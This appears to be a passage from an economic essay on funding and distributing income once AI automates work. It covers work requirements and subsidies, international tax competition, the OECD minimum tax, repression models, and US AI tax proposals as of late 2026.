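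Korinek and Juelfs (2022) apply the same test in *Preparing for the (Non-Existent?) Future of Work*. They accept encouraging work if it benefits other people, for example through social connections or political stability, or if workers undervalue what it does for them. Korinek and Lockwood's example of an undervalued benefit is the daily structure a job provides. Without either kind of benefit, Korinek and Juelfs argue, people should be free to decide whether to work without losing any of the transfer. Their utilitarian planner phases out work as machines produce more income, starting with people who produce little and do not enjoy their jobs.

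An older argument for work requirements, which does not depend on hidden benefits, is that they deter people who could earn more elsewhere. Timothy Besley and Stephen Coate showed in 1992 that this can help a government guarantee a minimum income at the lowest cost. If recipients must do 1,000 hours of public work a year, a surgeon who poses as a cleaner to claim the transfer gives up $100,000 in earnings, while a real cleaner gives up $20,000. Once automation has removed the surgeon's earning power, she has no reason to pose as a cleaner, and the requirement has nobody to deter.

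A maximin planner would also object to a work requirement because the people who cannot meet it, whether because they are ill, care for a relative or cannot find an employer, are likely to be among the worst off. The government can exempt them, but officials will wrongly refuse some, and each mistake takes the whole transfer from someone who may have nothing else. During the transition, the number of people who cannot find work could rise quickly, which would make these mistakes more common.

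Weinzierl prefers subsidizing work to requiring it or paying a large universal transfer. Korinek and Lockwood's model allows redistribution only through an equal payment, and he thinks governments should use the more flexible tax schedules that Mirrlees studied. He admits that nobody can know the full effects of a large, permanent universal income before trying one, but he suspects that it would do little to help societies cope with mass displacement. His subsidies, in the form of negative tax rates, would reward meaningful tasks that are unpaid today and new work created by public investment, for instance in space.

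The subsidy rates might have to be very large. To get the cleaner with a $40,000 transfer and a wage of $2 an hour to work 1,000 hours a year, the government would have to add $18 an hour to his pay, a subsidy of 900%. This would cost $18,000 a year per person. He would be better off than with the transfer alone, but he would prefer to have the same $18,000 added to his transfer.

Korinek and Juelfs' test also applies to Weinzierl's proposal. Someone who knows they find restoring old boats deeply meaningful will do it without a subsidy once the transfer covers their living costs. A subsidy is useful if they underestimate how much they would enjoy it, or if others benefit. Coaching a children's football team easily passes this test because the children benefit. Jobs in general might also pass if much of their value is the company of colleagues, since each person who quits leaves the others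 with less company, and nobody can restore it by returning alone.

### How people feel without work

Recipients in the trial reported higher wellbeing than the control group in the first year, but the difference disappeared by the second and third years. Since recipients still had the extra money, either they got used to it or something else offset the gain, and the data do not show which. The payments did not make them value work less. *New Research*, a web page by Sarah Miller, one of the trial's researchers, reports some evidence that recipients came to see work as more important, including as a condition for receiving government benefits.

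Evidence from people with no chance of a job is more direct. Reshmaan Hussam and colleagues ran an experiment with 745 Rohingya refugees in camps in Bangladesh, where few were allowed to work. Some received a weekly payment, some received the same amount for doing a simple job, and the rest were a control group. The job improved psychological wellbeing, mostly among men, while the cash alone did not. Two thirds of those given the job said they would keep doing it for no pay.

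This supports making work available more than it supports making it compulsory, because most of these workers evidently recognised the job's benefits. Camp life also offers little else to do, whereas a person with $40,000 a year, friends and a town to live in has more ways to find company and purpose.

Some of the harm of unemployment comes from falling short of what others expect. Clemens Hetschko, Andreas Knabe and Ronnie Schöb found that unemployed Germans became considerably more satisfied with life when they retired, although their daily lives changed little. People who retired from jobs had no such gain. If the label "unemployed" causes the harm, it should fade as not working becomes normal, and a work requirement would prolong it by treating people without jobs as failures. This argument fits a fully automated economy better than the transition to one, when most people still have jobs.

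Korinek and Juelfs suggest that, in the long run, a government might do better to provide the benefits of work without jobs. Clubs, classes and volunteer projects can give people company and structure without making them do tasks that a machine could do for a few dollars. It is uncertain how well they would replace jobs, since the refugee experiment did not test them.

### When an equal payment is not enough

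An equal transfer is best only if people need roughly the same amount. Someone who must spend $30,000 a year on care could not cover it with a transfer of $12,000. If everyone received $40,000, that person would have $10,000 left. An extra dollar would then be worth four times as much to them as to others under the utilitarian criterion, which uses the log of what remains after care, and 16 times as much under the prioritarian one. If everyone received $200,000, those ratios would fall to 1.2 and 1.4. All three planners would pay the whole $30,000 in each case, but failing to do so matters far more when the transfer is small.

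Paying it need not cost much. If 5% of Americans needed an average of $30,000 a year each, covering them would cost $125 a month per resident, and a $1,000 monthly payment would fall to $875 for everyone else. The planners would still disagree about people whom extra money helps little, such as those with an illness that no treatment can relieve.

Disability benefits now partly replace wages that people cannot earn and partly cover extra costs, such as carers and equipment. Once automation has ended paid work, the universal transfer will replace wages for everyone, and disability benefits will need to cover only the extra costs. During the transition, people who cannot work will still fall behind those who can, so they will need both wage replacement and help with extra costs.

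The cash trials provide little evidence about this group. Vivalt and colleagues' programme excluded people who received federal disability benefits or lived in publicly subsidised housing, so that they would not lose their benefits. Recipients also reported more work-limiting disabilities than the control group did, perhaps because they saw doctors more often. If so, some needs go unnoticed until people can afford a diagnosis. But the result also points to a problem with basing extra payments on need, because what people report can change with their circumstances.

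Governments can reduce false claims by providing help in kind, because hardly anyone wants a wheelchair or a nurse they do not need, while many people would accept an extra $30,000 in cash. Robots that provide care cheaply would make in-kind help easier to provide and would shrink the extra payment.

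## What limits redistribution when labour supply no longer does?

In the example of ten people and one owner, the maximin planner taxes capital income at 67% and pays everyone $38,500 a year. That calculation assumes the owner can respond only by saving less. If she can also put her next data centre in another country, the best rate is much lower.

### Taxing alone and taxing together

Imagine many small countries, each with ten people and one such owner. If every country raises its tax so that owners keep 1% less of their return, capital income falls by 0.5% everywhere, as in the original example. If only one country does so, suppose that a further 2.5% of its capital income moves abroad. The elasticity is then 0.5 for the world but 3 for a single country. The rate that raises the most revenue, 1 / (1 + e), is 67% for the world and 25% for the country. What each country can pay out depends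 on what the others charge:

| This country's rate | Rate everywhere else | Transfer per person in this country |
|---|---|---|
| 67% | 67% | $38,500 |
| 25% | 67% | $164,400 |
| 25% | 25% | $21,700 |
| 67% | 25% | $5,100 |

Every country is better off if all charge 67% than if all charge 25%. But while the others charge 67%, one country can more than quadruple its transfer by cutting its rate to 25%, because capital flows in. Once every country has cut its rate, none gains by raising it back to 67% alone. A maximin planner for the world therefore chooses a very different tax from a maximin planner for one country, even though they have the same values. The 2.5% is invented, though the large responses to local wealth taxes in Switzerland and Norway suggest that people react much more strongly when a lower rate is nearby.

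Governments already compete for AI capital in this way. *Taxing AI Necessary To Compensate Displaced Workers* (Sangeetha G, 2026) reports that India has given companies that use Indian data centres a 21-year tax holiday. American states compete by offering sales tax exemptions and property tax abatements, which *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) lists among the subsidies behind the current boom.

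Trammell and Patel expect automation to make capital even more mobile. Existing machines rarely move, but investors can put new ones elsewhere, so capital shifts between countries faster when it grows faster. Suppose an investor has equal capital in two countries, one raises its tax, and the investor puts all new investment in the other. At a 5% return, the low-tax country would take almost a decade to have twice as much capital as the high-tax one, but at a 100% return it would take less than a year. Robot factories would also need no skilled workers nearby, so they could be built almost anywhere, perhaps even in international waters or outer space, where no country has jurisdiction.

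A government can weaken this response by taxing its residents on their capital income wherever they earn it. Owners then can't avoid the tax by building abroad. They would have to emigrate, and people care much more about where they live than about where their capital is. But the government must find out what its residents own in other countries, and profits that a foreign company retains may not appear on anyone's tax return for decades.

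When governments run short of revenue, economists tend to recommend taxing labour because it is less mobile than capital, according to Transformer's *Why we need to think about taxing AI*. Tax competition therefore pushes governments back towards taxing wages as wages shrink.

### Profit shifting and the global minimum tax

Companies can also move profits without moving any machines. A firm might transfer its software patents to a subsidiary in a low-tax country and then pay the subsidiary to use them, so that the profit appears there. Windfall Trust's *A Progressive Global Corporate Tax For the Age of AI* cites estimates that companies shift around 40% of global corporate profits offshore and that this costs governments $100–240 billion a year. The 40% seems to come from research on the profits that multinationals make outside their home countries, and it would be far too high as a share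 of all corporate profits.

More than 140 countries have agreed in principle on two remedies, negotiated through the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. Pillar Two sets a minimum effective tax rate of 15% for multinationals with yearly revenue of at least €750 million. If one country charges less, others can collect the difference, so a tax haven gains little by charging nothing. Pillar One would let the countries where the largest companies have customers tax a quarter of those companies' profits above a 10% margin. According to Windfall Trust, Pillar One has stalled, mainly because of American objections, and Pillar Two is going ahead but exempts American multinationals. Since many of the largest AI companies are American, the exemption covers much of the income that matters here.

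In the example of many small countries, a 15% minimum would change nothing, because competition already leaves every country at 25%. A 50% minimum would raise the transfer from $21,700 to $35,400, which is 92% of what full cooperation could achieve. But every country would have to comply, because any country that didn't could undercut the rest.

Windfall Trust proposes building on both pillars. It would raise the minimum rate, perhaps to 25%, which it guesses would bring in at least $400 billion a year. That is about $50 for each person in the world, far too little to fund a universal transfer at today's profits. It would also raise the share of high profits taxable in customers' countries from 25% to as much as 50%. Suppose a company earns $40 billion on sales of $100 billion, and a country with 60 million people accounts for a tenth of the sales. At a 20% tax rate, the present plan gives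 that country $150 million, or $2.50 per resident, and a 50% share would raise this to $5 per resident.

Because only the largest and most profitable firms would pay the higher rate, the tax would be progressive across companies, but not necessarily across people. A teacher whose pension fund holds shares in a giant company would bear the higher rate, while a billionaire who owned a medium-sized firm would not. Windfall Trust acknowledges that companies might split themselves up to avoid the higher rate, and that the political obstacles are severe. Saadoun (2026), in *Taxing Tech in Age of AI Could Fund Human Rights*, sees a United Nations tax treaty as another way to tax multinational technology companies.

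### Countries that own few machines

Even with perfect enforcement, a country has little to tax if its people own few machines and few machines are located there. Suppose machine income is $100,000 per person in a rich country and $5,000 per person in a poor one with four times as many people, and in each country a few people own all the machines. With an elasticity of 0.5, a maximin planner pays each person $38,500 in the rich country and $1,900 in the poor one. A single maximin planner for both countries would pay everyone $9,200.

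The utilitarian and the prioritarian would also pool the money if they counted foreigners equally. Sending revenue abroad once it has been collected wastes nothing, and with log c a dollar adds 20 times as much utility for someone on $1,900 as for someone on $38,500. Counting foreigners equally therefore changes the transfer in the rich country by $29,000, while the choice of criterion changes it by a few hundred dollars. Rawls confined his maximin principle to a single society. He thought rich societies should help poor ones until they could sustain decent institutions, which is a much smaller duty than permanent sharing.

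Poor countries have mostly grown faster than rich ones over the past 75 years, because they could import equipment for their underused workers to use. Trammell and Patel expect this way of catching up to end when machines can replace workers. Countries' incomes per person would then stay roughly in proportion to the capital they started with. Natural resources would help only a few countries, since they account for little of the world's income and foreigners own many of them, including about half of South Africa's.

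A country without machines can still tax what its residents buy from foreign AI companies, or demand a share of those companies' profits, as Pillar One would allow. Current rules give such a country very little. According to Windfall Trust, Google pays more than 80% of its corporate tax in the United States, although less than half of its revenue comes from there. But if residents have lost their wages and own nothing, they will buy little from foreign companies, and a tax based on sales will raise little.

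Trammell and Patel recommend a worldwide progressive tax on capital itself. They concede that a consumption tax would be more efficient, but it would let ownership become ever more concentrated, and they think only redistributing capital keeps power widely spread. They also accept that a capital tax would slow growth more than one does today.

To limit that cost, they would start by taxing large inheritances. People care less about money they leave behind than about money they will spend, and about half of bequests are what remains when someone dies sooner than expected. A tax on bequests should therefore reduce saving by less than a tax on the living. The revenue could top up small inheritances, perhaps starting with a payment to every baby.

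The main weakness of international tax coordination is enforcement. Other countries can easily sanction today's tax havens because havens have small economies. A haven that attracted most of the world's robots could outgrow other countries and become too powerful to sanction. Trammell and Patel have some hope that AI could monitor compliance and make promises credible, but they call that hope tenuous.

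### When owners prefer repression

Capital owners who cannot leave can still resist redistribution. In *Automation and Repression*, Acemoglu, Gitmez and Shadmehr (2026) model a state that serves capital owners and faces workers who might revolt.

In their economy, either a machine or a worker can do any task. Firms automate until both cost the same, which happens when the automated share of tasks equals K / (K + L), where K is the amount of capital and L the number of workers. Wages stay at 1 however much capital there is. What changes is the prize for a successful revolt, which gives workers the income from capital. Each worker has a rough idea of how strong the regime is and joins only if enough others seem likely to join. The probability that the regime survives works out as

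(w + c) / b

where w is the wage a rebel gives up, c is the other cost of rebelling and b is the benefit of winning, which is proportional to capital income per worker. Suppose c is 0.5 and b is twice capital income per worker. With one unit of capital per worker, the regime survives with a probability of 1.5 / 2, or 75%. With three units, the probability is 1.5 / 6, or 25%, although nobody's wage has fallen.

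No single firm takes account of this risk, so firms automate more than owners as a group would like. A state that serves the owners could restrict automation, or it could reduce the risk in two other ways:

- It can tax incomes and provide public services, which workers would lose by revolting. More automation makes revolt more tempting, so the services must become more generous.
- It can pay for repression, which costs a fixed share of output however much firms automate.

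The main result follows from this difference in costs. Suppose that enough public services to prevent a revolt cost 5% of output when machines do half of all tasks and 20% when they do nine tenths, while an army and police cost 10% in both cases. Owners would choose public services at first and repression later. With the army in place, further automation costs them less, so they automate more, and returning to redistribution becomes more expensive. In the long run the economy ends up with repression unless the threat of revolt is very weak or repression is very costly. If the country starts as a democracy, owners become more willing to support a coup as capital grows.

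The result depends on the assumption of a fixed cost. Acemoglu and colleagues defend it by arguing that a state needs trained forces before it can suppress anyone. But soldiers have relatives among the unemployed, and their loyalty could become more expensive as inequality grows. AI may remove that check. Trammell and Patel point out that a robotic army would obey without any popular support. MIT's *How an “AI-tocracy” emerges* describes research finding that AI development in China and the use of facial recognition to suppress local unrest there reinforced each other.

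The historical evidence is mixed. When Mexican miners feared losing their jobs to machines, the state responded with repression, while the American authorities responded to the coal strikes of 1902 and 1943 by finding new ways to compensate workers. The model also assumes that the state serves only owners, which is not true of a working democracy. Some owners also want higher taxes. Acemoglu and colleagues quote an open letter in which 100 millionaires present the choice as "taxes or pitchforks".

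### What bargaining power people keep

Strikes work because employers lose output. If a robot can clean an office for $2 an hour, a cleaners' strike costs the employer almost nothing, and a general strike would cost owners little once machines did nearly everything. People would still have votes, legal rights, whatever shares they owned and the ability to cause trouble.

Trammell and Patel argue that people can have power because they are necessary for production or because they are "sufficient for destruction", and that AI may spread destructive abilities widely, for instance by helping people to engineer viruses. They place some hope in a society deliberately giving ordinary people enough power to demand a say, much as people go to the gym now that their jobs no longer keep them fit, though they do not want anyone to threaten the rich with a virus. But Acemoglu and colleagues find that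 repression becomes more attractive to the state as the threat of revolt grows, because a stronger threat takes larger concessions to defuse. Spreading destructive power might therefore lead to more surveillance rather than larger transfers.

Votes and legal rights can protect redistribution after the threat of revolt has passed. *Crisis without Collapse* (2026), building on earlier work by Acemoglu and James Robinson, describes an elite that redistributes just enough to prevent a revolt. Because the danger soon passes, people believe only promises that are hard to withdraw, such as the right to vote, constitutional social rights or a welfare state that pays out automatically. Across Europe between 1820 and 1938, governments tended to extend the vote when revolution seemed more likely. Bismarck introduced social insurance in Germany in the 1880s while banning the socialist party whose supporters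 he was trying to win over.

Under this theory, the transfer depends on how dangerous the poor are, not on the welfare weights of the three planners. A maximin planner would consider it much too small whenever the poor were weak. Timing also matters, because workers who still have jobs can strike. They can therefore secure a transfer that rises with output, or public ownership of shares, more easily than they could after automation. Laws can still change later, but repealing a payment that everyone receives is harder than refusing to introduce one.

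### Taxes as a source of legitimacy

Weinzierl argues that taxing capital helps people accept the economic system as legitimate, a reason that does not depend on fear of revolt. Most countries tax capital income although standard theory advises against it, and he infers that the theory leaves out a purpose of taxation that may be more fundamental than maximising wellbeing. If voters already want owners taxed, he expects them to want it much more when AI has made those owners enormously rich.

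None of the three criteria captures legitimacy. Suppose a consumption tax and a capital income tax left everybody with the same consumption in every year, but people saw only the capital income tax as making owners pay their share. Weinzierl would choose the capital income tax, but utilitarian, prioritarian and maximin planners would be indifferent, because each judges a policy by the wellbeing it produces.

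The planners would still care whether the system broke down. Suppose taxing capital cut the yearly chance of a breakdown from 1% to 0.5%, and a breakdown would permanently halve everyone's consumption. A utilitarian with log utility who discounts the future by 4% a year would accept a permanent 6% cut in everyone's consumption for this. Nobody knows the real probabilities, so this calculation shows only that a small effect on stability could outweigh a good deal of lost investment.

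Weinzierl's inference from current practice is open to question. Governments may tax capital because they cannot tell profits from wages, or because lawmakers need money and voters do not notice corporate taxes. Evidence on what people consider fair would be more direct, and polls suggest support for taxing AI. Ramzanali cites two, both published by campaigning organisations. In one, 64% of voters in battleground states favoured new taxes on AI and large technology companies. In the other, 69% of working-class voters favoured taxing large corporations that replace workers with AI.

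### Where policy stands in late 2026

AI companies currently pay little tax. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI make losses and so owe no federal corporate income tax, as Ramzanali notes. Four profitable companies that supply or distribute AI paid effective federal rates well below the 21% statutory rate: 7.9% for Alphabet, 3.6% for Meta, 2.4% for Microsoft and 1.4% for Amazon. Low rates during an investment boom are not necessarily a loophole, because a cash-flow tax would also let firms deduct the cost of new data centres immediately and pay more tax later. The government will collect that later tax only if the firms make the profits and keep them in the country.

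Ramzanali lists 34 possible taxes, from local fees on data centres to a federal wealth tax, but doesn't recommend any one of them. Several are before Congress. According to Thomson Reuters, the AI Tax and Work Protection Act would tax certain uses of AI, especially those that lead to job cuts, and spend the money on new work. Senator Ron Wyden has proposed limiting tax benefits for data centres and adding an excise tax. In June, Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill for a public fund that would own shares in AI companies. A *New York Times* column quoted on TaxProf Blog describes his plan as a one-time tax that would give the public half the shares of the leading firms. A one-time tax reaches existing companies that cannot easily leave, but founders of future companies could incorporate elsewhere.

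Elena Patel and Aparna Mathur of the Brookings Institution survey the options in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (October 2026). Gordon and Patel compared the leading ones two months earlier in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here*, and argued that a special tax on AI cannot both slow its adoption and raise a lot of money. A tax that cut AI use by 80% would collect only from the remaining 20%.

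- A tax on the computing power used to train models discourages the training that improves them, and collects less as training becomes more efficient.
- A token tax falls on productive and wasteful uses alike.
- A tax on windfall profits does little harm, but such profits are hard to identify and may be years away.

Gordon and Patel would rather tax all capital income more effectively. They cite projections by Karen Dynan, Douglas Elmendorf and Louise Sheiner in which AI leaves American federal debt lower than it would otherwise be in every scenario, by 39 to 49 percentage points of GDP over three decades. Debt would still rise from 101% of GDP to at least 126% by 2056. The reduction is largest when workers lose their jobs to AI and the gains go to the top. In that case, debt would drop below today's level if the government taxed those gains at ordinary income tax rates.

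The think tank RAND is more pessimistic about revenue. In *If AI Takes the Jobs, Who Will Pay the Taxes?*, Wenger (2026) reports an estimate that AI could displace 10 to 15% of the hours Americans work over the next 15 years, mostly in highly paid jobs such as law and software. Taxes on labour provide about two thirds of federal revenue. Wenger considers four scenarios for the revenue loss, based on whether displaced workers find new jobs and whether AI firms can charge monopoly prices. Wenger favours tax changes that would raise demand for workers and bring in revenue from sources other than wages.

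These scenarios come from *Federal Revenue When AI Replaces Labor* (Price and Suresh, 2026). If a few firms control AI, most of the lost wages become profits, but corporate tax rates would have to roughly double to match the rates on labour. If AI is available at cost, competition removes the profits and prices fall, so the government cannot replace lost wage taxes by taxing companies. Lower prices would make each dollar of a transfer buy more but would not shrink the government's existing debts. Price and Suresh recommend relying more on corporate and excise taxes, stopping firms from moving intellectual property to foreign subsidiaries, and planning income support in advance. They would also consider special taxes or nationalisation if a few firms make windfall profits.

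Adam Michel of Cato opposes any new tax on AI, and *The AI Panic Is Producing Terrible Tax Ideas* (Michel 2026) starts from the claim that labour is not losing ground. Workers' share of net income, which leaves out the cost of replacing worn-out machines, is close to its long-run average of 69%. This is consistent with the record low of 49.6% for employees' pay, which is a share of gross income. If an economy produces $100, spends $20 replacing machines and pays $55 in wages, labour's share is 55% of gross income and 69% of net income. The net share is the better guide to who has money to spend, so Michel has a good reply to anyone who treats the record low as proof that owners have already taken workers' income. But today's net share cannot show what will happen once machines do most of the work.

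Michel also denies that the tax code favours capital. The top federal rate on corporate profits paid out to shareholders, counting the taxes on both the company and the investor, is about 40%, close to the top rate on wages. Existing taxes would therefore reach exceptional profits from AI. The economist Douglas Holtz-Eakin similarly argues in Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* that taxes on income and consumption will still work when AI produces the income.

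Michel's objection that owners pass capital taxes on to workers would no longer apply once nobody earned a wage. He also calculates that taking all of next year's projected $1.4 trillion of AI spending would not cover the current federal deficit. It would pay for about a third of a $1,000 monthly transfer to every American. This is a strong argument against promising today to fund such a transfer with an AI tax, but the tax base would be much larger in a fully automated economy, where machine income would be nearly all of GDP.

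His warning that a heavy American tax would send AI development offshore will remain relevant for longer, because it concerns one country's elasticity, which automation would probably raise. The warning would matter much less if other countries charged similar rates, but the United States has kept its multinationals out of the main agreement to bring those rates closer together.
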